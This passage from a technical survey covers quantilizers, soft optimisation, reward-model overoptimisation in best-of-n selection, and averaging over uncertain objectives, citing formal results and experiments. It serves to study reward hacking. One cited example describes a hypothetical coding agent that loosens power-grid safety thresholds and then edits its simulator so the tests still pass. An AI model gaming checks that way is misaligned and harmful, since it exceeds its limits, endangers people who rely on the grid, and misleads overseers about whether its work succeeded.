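The same distinction explains why a chooser shouldn't always pick the option at the 95th percentile, a question raised in the comments under *Explained simply quantilizers*. Doing so turns a candidate with tiny base probability into a certainty, so there is no useful limit on its hidden harm. Another commenter suggests drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile to avoid the top. That can help if the chooser has reason to think the danger lies at the very top. In the Gaussian example, a draw from the top hundredth that leaves out the top thousandth is worth 1.83 if the disaster scores highest, slightly more than the full draw's 1.78. If the disaster is somewhere inside the narrower band, the narrower draw is worth 1.72.

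### Objections and replies

**The base distribution has to be safe.** If the disaster had a base probability of one in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick it a tenth of the time and lose 100 on average. A quantilizer also can't correct a bad proxy, because if every high-scoring action is harmful, so is every action in the top fraction.

Defenders usually propose human behaviour as the base distribution, taken either from records or from a model that imitates people. Drawing candidates from the base distribution also addresses the worry that a very intelligent system could fill the top fraction with thousands of slight variations on one dangerous plan, because splitting a plan into variations leaves their combined base probability unchanged. A language model is a less reassuring base, since it learns partly from fiction, in which people do many things that real people wouldn't.

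**A quantilizer may be equivalent to a maximiser with restricted output.** A maximiser that can send only ten bits can choose among 1,024 plans. If those plans are random samples from the base distribution, the best of them lies at about the top thousandth on average, which is roughly where a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 draws. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, a plan of n bits has a base probability of very roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well as the best n-bit plan. Critics conclude that quantilizing is no safer than restricting an AI system's output, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

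But this equivalence concerns only scores, and hidden costs depend on what the bits select from. Using ten bits to choose among 1,024 things a person might have done can't produce anything that no person would do, whereas a few more bits might be enough to specify a short, dangerous computer program. The objection is therefore strong against a base distribution over arbitrary programs but much weaker against one over human actions.

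**Repeated use weakens the guarantee.** Two separate draws from the top eighth can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If hidden harms add up across decisions, the expected total is still at most eight times the base level. It can be far higher if the harm depends on the combination of actions. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the result as software. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under a coin toss, but together they could spell out a dangerous program that coin tosses would essentially never produce.

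Applying the rule once to the whole sequence restores the guarantee but gives up most of the benefit. Over 100 decisions like those in the Gaussian example, separate draws at q = 0.01 gain 188 in total, though they can make a particular sequence 10²⁰⁰ times more likely. One draw from the top hundredth of all sequences gains only 19. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives an algorithm for step-by-step decisions whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It generalises the case where costs arise independently, so it doesn't solve the problem of the trading program.

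**Nobody knows the right q.** In the Gaussian example, the best q depends on the base distribution's expected hidden cost. If this cost is 0.01 but the chooser thinks it is 0.001, they will set q at 0.0045 and get −0.15 instead of the possible 1.28. If the cost is 0.001 but they think it is 0.01, they will set q at about 0.036 and get 1.53 instead of 1.85. Underestimating the cost loses more than overestimating it, so a chooser who is unsure should prefer a larger fraction. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen proposes deriving q from a theoretical bound on how badly a learned proxy can err on new cases. In the comments, he argues that this makes people less tempted to tamper with q, and concedes that the method still slightly favours policies with overestimated scores.

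People also disagree about whether anyone could build a quantilizer. The *Quantilization* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appeared, calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In comments on a newsletter from the research group Forethought, an author describes training one as an open problem. Commenters under *Explained simply quantilizers* think it would be easy to build one with a language model by sampling many answers, scoring them and picking at random from the best, though one of them expects the results to be too poor for practical use.

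The sampling version is sound, at least for moderate fractions. If a program draws 1,000 answers and picks one of the ten best at random, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, because each of the 1,000 samples has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. But a very small q requires many samples, and it is difficult to find a base model that is safe over long tasks.

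### Tests in games

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, gives an early formal result. Its agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but one does so only because of a faulty sensor and has a true reward of 0. The random pick gives an expected true reward of at least 0.89, while an agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may pick the faulty one and get nothing.

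Carey tested quantilizers built from human demonstrations in three games. In Mountain Car, the player has to drive out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which players can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey's measure of true value penalises this trick. Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained neural networks to imitate only the top fraction. Carey compared these networks with others that imitated all the demonstrations, and with agents that learned by trial and error to maximise the proxy.

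The maximisers earned high proxy scores but low true value in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of reaching the finish, and the robot fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game, even the two where theory offers no guarantee.

They did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only of the baselines that maximise. Video Pinball should have been the best case for quantilization, since hidden effects there can only be harmful. But Carey had only 380 demonstrations of it, so the top hundredth contains about four games, too few for a network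 to learn much from. The theorem also assumes that the chooser draws from the exact top fraction, which Carey's networks could only approximate.

### Soft optimisation when beliefs are wrong

Soft optimisation covers rules that favour high scores without always choosing the highest. In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects, studied when a chooser would want such a rule. Their *AISC team report* begins with the case against soft optimisation, which is that no softer rule beats taking the highest corrected score if the chooser's beliefs about the errors are correct.

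The team's examples show that those corrected values can look strange. In one, each candidate's error is Gaussian with a random standard deviation that the chooser can't see, so the errors as a whole are heavy-tailed. In another, which the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1, and expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases. A quantilizer can also do badly in this second example, because the best candidates may score well below the top fraction.

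In practice, the chooser's beliefs are only estimates, so the corrected score is another proxy, and taking its maximum selects for mistakes in those beliefs. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. They doubt that adding beliefs about one's own beliefs would help, because any knowledge that improved the correction should already have been in it. They therefore considered soft optimisers as a fallback, but had not finished testing them when they wrote the report. The report explains why a softer rule might help but does not show that one does.

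They also point out that soft optimisers are already common. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, follows noisy estimates of the slope. With a constant step size, it never settles at the minimum of the loss, and in high dimensions it rarely gets very close. Quantilizers behave similarly in high dimensions. If candidates are spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball around the best point, 99 per cent of the ball's volume lies in the outer 5 per cent of its radius, so almost every draw from the top fraction will only just make the cutoff.

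### When maximising does worse than doing nothing

Taylor's theorem allows any costs, so it doesn't predict that a maximiser will find a disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a maximiser will. In its setup, a designer gives a highly capable agent a proxy that scores outcomes, and the agent, which knows how its environment works, finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The paper compares this policy with an uninformed one, chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences.

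An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world so that no human could live in it. In another of their examples, a coding agent manages software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted.

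Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain for the maximiser to reach a given safety threshold. True values lie between −1 and 1. If the threshold is V†, ε is a number slightly above the average result of maximising an arbitrary goal, and p is the largest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over environments, the proxy needs at least

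(1/p) · KL(V† ‖ ε)

bits, where the KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. The factor 1/p arises because many safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives. With less information, the maximiser falls below the threshold, and the threshold can be as high as the value of the best uninformed policy.

How worrying this is depends on the parameters. If V† = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues expect a single outcome to take terabytes to specify, and the requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of another. An extension allows for groups of equally good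 outcomes, but still assumes that the value of one group provides no information about the value of another.

They prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. If the base policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better result than any uninformed policy, however little information the designer can convey.

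Very light optimisation pressure changes expected true value in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true value among the base policies. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first, even if maximising it would be catastrophic. The theorem doesn't show how large the gain is or how to find the right amount of pressure, so the abstract's claim that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is stronger than what is proved.

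In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth reaches a related conclusion for a setting with no uncertainty about the environment. When resources are limited and a proxy measures only some of the features that matter, maximising it drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, since anything spent on those features could have raised the score instead. A university department that counts only publications, for example, will eventually publish many variations of the same paper.

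The gain in the measured features may be worth the sacrifice, so Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance to prove harm. It holds if some unmeasured feature is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. Neth prefers this to an earlier condition by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which guarantees harm only if the unmeasured features can fall far enough, and which implies that there is no limit to how bad things can get.

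In Neth's example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, and the proxy is happiness alone. The budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below zero. The best plan has 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising happiness gives 4.25 of it and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each.

A quantilizer does better here than the maximiser, because plans slightly below the maximum happiness still allow a fair amount of beauty. If the base distribution is uniform over all the plans that the budget allows, a random draw from all of them is worth about 3.8, the happiest plan is worth 4.25, and a random draw from the happiest tenth is worth about 5.0. Someone who starts with 3 of each should still refuse all three options, since the present state is worth 6.

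Neth's own suggestion is "chill optimization", which means optimizing the proxy, stopping as soon as true value starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy. The chooser only has to know whether things are getting better or worse, which requires much less than a full measure of true value. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have an unrelated cause such as a natural disaster. With an AI system, the method also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

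## Language-model answers ranked by reward models

A language model that answers a question badly at first may answer it well on the fifth attempt. Developers use best-of-n to benefit from this without retraining the model. They sample n answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is usually a second language model that outputs a number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one.

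Every answer is an independent sample from the base model, so the calibration curve describes the whole procedure. Researchers can also measure that curve, because they can determine the true value of thousands of answers. They check the final answer to a maths problem or run a program against tests, and assign a true value of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect.

Open-ended requests, such as one for a short story, have no answer key, so researchers often use a large reward model's score in place of human judgement and call it the gold score. They then train smaller reward models on labels from the large model and use them as proxies. This makes measurement easier, but it shows only how far the small models' scores depart from the large model's. Any errors in the gold score are treated as part of an answer's true value.

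### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the experiment that most later work builds on in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They used each proxy to choose among n answers and recorded the gold score of the chosen answer. As n grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

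They measured the strength of selection by its KL divergence from the base model, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from the weight n·u^(n−1) that best-of-n places on quantile u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that weight over the chosen answers, which equals log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] is −1/n for the best of n. The divergence is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers, 3.17 for the best of 64, and 5.91 for the best of 1,000. Increasing the divergence by one unit requires about 2.7 times as many answers.

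With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score closely follows

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The formula describes a parabola in d, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak is at 10 answers, the top scorer should be no better than a random draw at about 740 answers. If the peak is at 100, this takes about 5 million. A developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or three therefore loses little.

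Larger proxies and more training data both improved the results, although proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so it is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

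Gao and colleagues point out that independent Gaussian noise can't explain the fall. The noise must have been non-Gaussian or have depended on the answers, but their experiments don't show which.

### Five possible answers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give only five answers, and two different proxies score them.

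| Answer | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random answer has an expected true value of 0.3085. Selecting by proxy A more than doubles this value at first but later erases the gain, while selecting by proxy B lowers it from the start.

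| Answers sampled (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value, proxy A | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Expected true value, proxy B | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Proxy A gives its highest score to e, a poor answer that the model rarely writes. Among eight answers, the top scorer is e only 4 per cent of the time and c, the best answer, 55 per cent of the time. Among a thousand, it is e 99 per cent of the time. With 87 or more answers, the top scorer is worth less on average than a random draw. A developer could not detect this from proxy A's average score over all the model's answers, which is 0.30, almost exactly the average true value.

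Proxy B's largest mistake is on answer a, which the model writes half the time, so selection soon returns only a. Even then, the KL divergence from the base model is only log 2, or 0.69, whereas always returning answer e would give a divergence of 5.3. A limit on divergence that would prevent most of the damage from proxy A could therefore allow all of the damage from proxy B.

Wahi also shows that if proxy errors span a range of width M, any method that stays within a divergence of K can increase average disappointment by at most M√(K/2) compared with a random draw. Limiting divergence therefore limits how misleading the scores can become, but doesn't guarantee that selection helps.

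### Why the best-of-n curve has so few turns

Under proxy A, the calibration curve is 0 for the lower half of the ranking, 0.5 from there to the 80th percentile, 0.9 up to the 96th, 0.4 up to the 99.5th, and 0.1 above that. It rises and then falls, so it has one turning point. The best-of-n curve also has one, which is consistent with the theorem by Gui and colleagues that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the calibration curve.

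Their proof looks at what one more answer adds to n existing ones. If the new answer outscores the current leader, it jumps over every quantile between the two. For a given quantile u, this happens when the first n answers all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). The change in expected true value is therefore the sum of all the steps in the calibration curve, each multiplied by this probability. For proxy A it is

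0.25·0.5ⁿ + 0.08·0.8ⁿ − 0.02·0.96ⁿ − 0.0015·0.995ⁿ.

The first two terms are gains from the steps up, and the last two are losses from the steps down. With each extra answer, the first two shrink by a half and a fifth, but the last two shrink by only 4 per cent and half a per cent. The eighth answer still adds 0.002, and the ninth subtracts 0.001. Once the losses exceed the gains, they continue to do so, so the curve can't rise again. The same argument works for every calibration curve with a single peak, because the falling part lies at higher quantiles than the rising part.

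For curves with more turns, the proof extends Descartes' rule of signs, which says that a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have changes of sign. The steps of the calibration curve act as the coefficients. As n grows, the benefit of adding one more answer to best-of-n therefore changes sign at most as many times as the calibration curve switches between rising and falling.

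If the calibration curve has a single peak, developers can raise n until another answer no longer helps, without missing a better result at a larger n. They do have to check that the curve has a single peak, because a curve averaged over many questions can have several even if each question's own curve has only one, for example when easy questions peak early and hard ones late.

### Sixty-five real pairings

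Gui and colleagues then looked for downturns in a public collection of answers whose correctness is known. Four language models from 2024 had each written answers to questions in maths, science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following, with 32 answers per question. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

For each pairing, the researchers calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four top-scoring ones minus the share among all 32. It was negative in only six pairings, all on the programming task. The table shows the best number of answers for each of these six, and how much the share of correct answers fell between that number and 32.

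| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best n | Loss at n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | 1 | 0.171 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | 1 | 0.076 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | 2 | 0.059 |

With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, choosing the top scorer clearly did harm from the start. A random program was correct more often than the top scorer of 32, by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 percentage points respectively. InternLM2-1.8B showed the same pattern, but its loss was smaller and could be due to chance after correcting for the number of pairings tested. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of the six reward models, so size did not prevent the harm.

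Some arithmetic explains which models did best with a single answer. Suppose that a share μ of the answers to a question are correct, and that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one with probability A. The higher-scoring of two answers is then correct with probability

μ² + 2μ(1 − μ)A,

which is more than μ exactly when A is above one half. Rank accuracy estimates A across all the questions, and it is below 0.5 for the four reward models with a best n of 1 and above 0.5 for the other two.

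When A is below one half, picking the lower-scoring of two answers beats a random draw by exactly as much as picking the higher-scoring one falls short of it. Relying on this would be unwise, because the direction of the error depended on which model had written the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of 0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also switched sign between answer-writing models. An n that is safe for one combination of reward model and answer-writing model may therefore be harmful for another.

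The incorrect programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were about 13 per cent longer than other incorrect programs, and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include a description of what it does. They were less likely to contain examples or tests. These are correlations, so they don't establish that polish raised the scores.

A second experiment used many more candidates per problem, with Qwen2.5-7B writing 256 answers to each of 1,819 maths problems and four reward models scoring them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of them showed a statistically reliable drop in correctness as the number of candidates grew. But when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers to the harder problems without seeing the questions, correctness was highest with 4 candidates and 6 percentage points lower with 256.

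An unfamiliar input format may have caused much of Tulu-3's downturn when the question was removed, because the answer then appeared where a user's message normally goes. When Gui and colleagues put a placeholder where the question had been, the reliable downturn disappeared even though the reward model still didn't receive the question, so the missing question alone doesn't explain it. A seemingly trivial change to the input can greatly change how far selection is safe.

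### Capping n or selecting more softly

When a reward model's highest scores are unreliable, a developer who has labelled answers can either sample fewer answers or keep all of them and favour the top scores less strongly. Gui and colleagues compared the two approaches. They split each set of questions in half, chose the settings on one half, measured the results on the other, and then swapped the halves.

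The first rule limits n only if the tail excess is negative, and otherwise takes the top scorer of 32. The second always uses all 32 answers. It converts each score to a rank u between 0 and 1 and picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(λu), where λ is the setting that worked best on the first half. The table shows the gain in percentage points over always taking the top scorer of 32, with 95 per cent intervals.

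| Pairings | Capping n | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) |
| The six with a negative tail excess | 9.24 (5.19 to 13.83) | 9.16 (5.11 to 13.39) |

The six problem cases account for nearly all of the benefit. Judging from the figures, soft selection lost about 0.2 points on average over the other 59, presumably because it sometimes passed over a top-scoring answer that was the right choice. The difference between capping the number of answers and using soft selection is too small to matter. The two hardly differ at all in the worst cases, because if selection hurts from the start, the best cap is a single answer and the best soft rule is close to an even draw.

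The tail excess predicted very well where a cap would help, but rank accuracy did about as well, so developers may not need the tail excess to find such cases. In theory, a reward model can order most answers correctly and still fail at the very top, as happened in the simulations where noise depended on quality. But in these 65 pairings, the reward models with bad tails were also bad at ranking in general.

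### Rules between a random draw and the maximum

Other researchers have proposed more elaborate rules for choosing among sampled answers. All of these rules give more weight to answers with higher scores, but they differ in how quickly the weight grows with the score and in whether the developer needs labelled answers to set the rule.

**Soft best-of-n** draws one of n answers at random, weighting each by e^(λU), where U is the reward model's score. With many answers, its choices approach those of a model trained perfectly under a KL penalty of strength 1/λ, although the model stays unchanged. Its drawback is that developers have to set both n and λ.

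**Best-of-Poisson**, from Khalaf and colleagues, has only one setting, μ. The rule draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many answers and takes the top scorer. Averaging the best-of-n weights n·u^(n−1) over the Poisson distribution gives a weight of

(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1))

on quantile u. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as ranks are, this is remarkably close to the exponential rule. At the same average score, its KL divergence is higher by at most 0.007.

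Best-of-Poisson picks n at random, so its expected true value is an average of best-of-n results and can't exceed the best of them. A developer who knows the best n should use that n. Best-of-Poisson is more useful to someone who wants to stay close to the base model or to imitate penalised training at many penalty strengths.

**HedgeTune** is a method for choosing n, λ or μ. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. It converts the scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which expected true value stops rising, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, with n treated as a continuous number, the slope is zero where the average of

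V·(1/n + log u)

over the chosen answers is zero. The search relies on the curve turning at most once. With a more complicated calibration curve, it may stop at a point that isn't the best one. Khalaf and colleagues report that selection tuned in this way clearly outperforms ordinary best-of-n at little extra computing cost.

**InferenceTimePessimism** makes the weights grow much more slowly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as an optimal algorithm and concludes that best-of-n can be suboptimal in general. The rule replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of each answer's change in probability relative to the base model. The best weights under this penalty rise in a straight line with the score. In the simplified form that Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, analyse, scores lie between 0 and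 1 and the weight is

1 + U/λ.

An answer that scores 1.0 gets at most twice the weight of one that scores 0.5, however small λ is. Under the exponential rule, the ratio of their weights grows without limit as selection becomes stronger.

Wahi's five answers show the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. The table assumes a very large pool of answers for the exponential and straight-line rules.

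| Rule | Proxy A, best setting | Proxy A, strongest selection | Proxy B, strongest selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Exponential weights | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Straight-line weights | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The straight-line rule does 0.03 worse than a perfectly chosen n, but it keeps its gain under proxy A even at the strongest selection, and under proxy B it ends only slightly below a random draw's 0.31. Part of this safety comes from simplifying the full solution, which also subtracts a constant from every score and gives no weight to answers that fall below zero. With a small enough λ, the full solution picks only the top scorer.

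None of the four rules comes close to 0.9, the value of answer c, because they all favour the highest scores to some degree, and those scores are misleading under proxy A. A developer who had measured the calibration curve would look for answer c instead.

**Best-of-Tails** tries to choose between boldness and caution separately for each question. The weight is

[1 + (α − 1)U/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

which becomes exponential as α approaches 1 and a straight line at α = 2. The rule sets α by looking at how the best scores are spread out below the maximum possible score of 1. It takes the K highest scores, where K is about the square root of the number of answers, and averages over them the logarithm of

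(1 − the highest score outside the top K) / (1 − this score).

The result, κ, is large if the gap to the maximum shrinks quickly among the top scores. The rule then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ.

Suppose K is 2 and κ₀ is 0.25. If the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, κ is 0.75 and α is 1.75, so the rule is cautious. If they are 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, κ is only 0.03 and α is 1.11, so the rule strongly favours the top scorer.

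Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on grade-school maths, competition maths, and multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry. They used three models to write answers, four reward models to score them, and up to 1,024 answers per question. As the number of answers grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then got worse. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this decline but soon stopped improving. Best-of-Tails mostly avoided the decline and reached higher true values than InferenceTimePessimism. The results were similar on open-ended requests, where another reward model's score was treated as the true value.

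These downturns in maths seem to conflict with the results of Gui and colleagues, who found none when their reward models saw the full question. Hsu and colleagues sampled up to four times as many answers and used different answer-writing models and reward models, which could explain the difference. Their main comparison also tests best-of-n after n has grown too large. A developer with labelled answers would cap n before that point, so a fairer test is whether Best-of-Tails beats best-of-n at the n where best-of-n does best.

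The theory behind Best-of-Tails has two weak points. Hsu and colleagues derive their advice from an upper limit on the loss, but the rule with the lowest limit need not have the lowest loss. More importantly, κ describes the spread of the scores, whereas the harm depends on whether good or bad answers receive the highest scores. In the 65 pairings, a similar measure of spread was worse than a coin toss at predicting where a cap would help. Because that measure isn't κ and the data didn't allow a direct test of Best-of-Tails, this result casts doubt on the theory but doesn't refute it.

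Best-of-Tails is attractive because it needs no true values when it chooses an answer. Labelled answers to open-ended requests are expensive, and a developer without them can't measure a calibration curve. But Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of κ can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

### How much selection the training data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate stronger selection. Gao and colleagues saw improvements with more data but found no clean formula for them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the base model, the achievable gain in true value is roughly proportional to

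√(min{log M, K}).

This follows from a simple model in which the true values of all possible answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and only a share p of the answers suit any question. The gain over a random suitable answer then has two limits.

The first comes from the divergence. Without information about the answers, a choice gains nothing on average, and a rule that departs from such a choice by a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the question. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so the most they can hope for is the best of about 2pM answers. For Gaussian values, that is at most

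σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

above average.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that developers can come close to these limits by comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers. This works even if the people comparing them sometimes prefer the worse one. With enough data and a large enough divergence, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

In this model, the permitted divergence should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller divergence doesn't use all the information in the data, and a larger one brings no more gain. For best-of-n, the divergence is about log n − 1, so n can grow as a power of M. The two proofs give a power between one half and one, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify sampling between ten and a hundred times as many answers.

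The gains grow very slowly. If they are proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises them by only 40 per cent.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by the gold model. They tried each proxy on 128 new questions, with up to 8,192 answers per question, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

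A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and did slightly better when about a third of the comparisons were wrong. With the two larger proxies and correct comparisons, √(log M) had a small but statistically significant advantage. The data therefore show clearly that returns diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain.

The advice about divergence has weaker support than the formula for the gains. The fits concern how high the gold score gets, but the advice is about the amount of selection at which it peaks. The theory also doesn't predict that the gold score will fall after a peak. In the proof, the proxy is each answer's expected true value given the comparisons, so it is already a corrected score, and selecting too strongly neither helps nor harms. The gold score did fall with the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained, so those models can't have been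 corrected in this sense. For such models, log M is at best a guide to how the limit on selection grows, and developers still have to find that limit by checking some of the chosen answers.

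## Averaging several candidate objectives: Bayesian mixtures and reward-model ensembles

So far the chooser has had one proxy score. Often there are several, because nobody is sure what true value consists of or because several imperfect scorers have rated the same candidates. The chooser can then pick one score at random and maximise it, or maximise the average of all the scores.

### Averaging over an unknown error

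Stuart Armstrong, who has defended averaging in several essays, starts from the least that a chooser could know. In *All I know is Goodhart*, an agent knows the proxy score U(π) of every policy π, meaning every plan of action it could follow. It doesn't know the error X, but it has a probability distribution over the errors the score might contain. Suppose this distribution is symmetric, so that every possible error X is exactly as likely as its mirror image −X. The expected true value of a policy is then

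E[V(π)] = U(π) − E[X(π)] = U(π),

because each error cancels against its mirror image. An agent that takes full account of its uncertainty therefore still maximises the proxy.

Armstrong argues that people who worry about Goodhart's law don't believe in this symmetry. Suppose a factory should make nails, but its score counts straight pieces of metal. The mirror image of this error belongs to a different goal, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. What people do believe is that pushing the score to its maximum leaves things worse than some default policy, such as carrying on as before. Call the default d and the policy with the highest score m. The belief is that V(d) > V(m), and substituting V = U − X gives

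X(m) − X(d) > U(m) − U(d).

The right side can't be negative, because no policy scores higher than m. So if an error meets this condition, its mirror image fails it, which means the condition excludes at least half of the original probability. The remaining errors generally don't average to zero, and the agent now maximises the score minus their average.

For example, suppose there are three policies and four equally likely errors, which form two mirror-image pairs.

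| | Default | Moderate | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| True value under error A | 0 | 4 | −6 |
| True value under the mirror image of A | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| True value under error B | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| True value under the mirror image of B | 0 | 14 | 22 |
| Average over all four | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Average over A and B only | 0 | 1 | −4 |

The default beats the policy with the highest score only under A and B. An agent that knows this much chooses the moderate policy.

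A commenter under the essay points out that this may achieve little, because the condition concerns a single policy and the agent can look for another with almost the same score. Suppose a fourth policy scores 9.9 and its error is symmetric and unrelated to the other policies' errors. Its expected true value is still 9.9, so the agent picks it. The condition helps only if the errors of different high-scoring policies tend to be correlated.

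Another commenter adds that even an agent that knows what kind of term its proxy omits may not know when to stop. As in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the measured and unmeasured quantities share a budget. In the commenter's case, the budget has some slack at first, so true value rises before it falls. An agent that doesn't know the size of the budget or the weight of the missing term can't tell when true value will start to fall.

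### Drawing one objective at random

Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can move one square per turn, or stay put, on a row of three squares. One candidate objective gives a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent and can't learn more about which is correct. To maximise the weighted average of the two, it goes left and stays there forever, for an expected 0.501 points per turn. It never visits the right square, even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points, which looks like a typical Goodhart failure.

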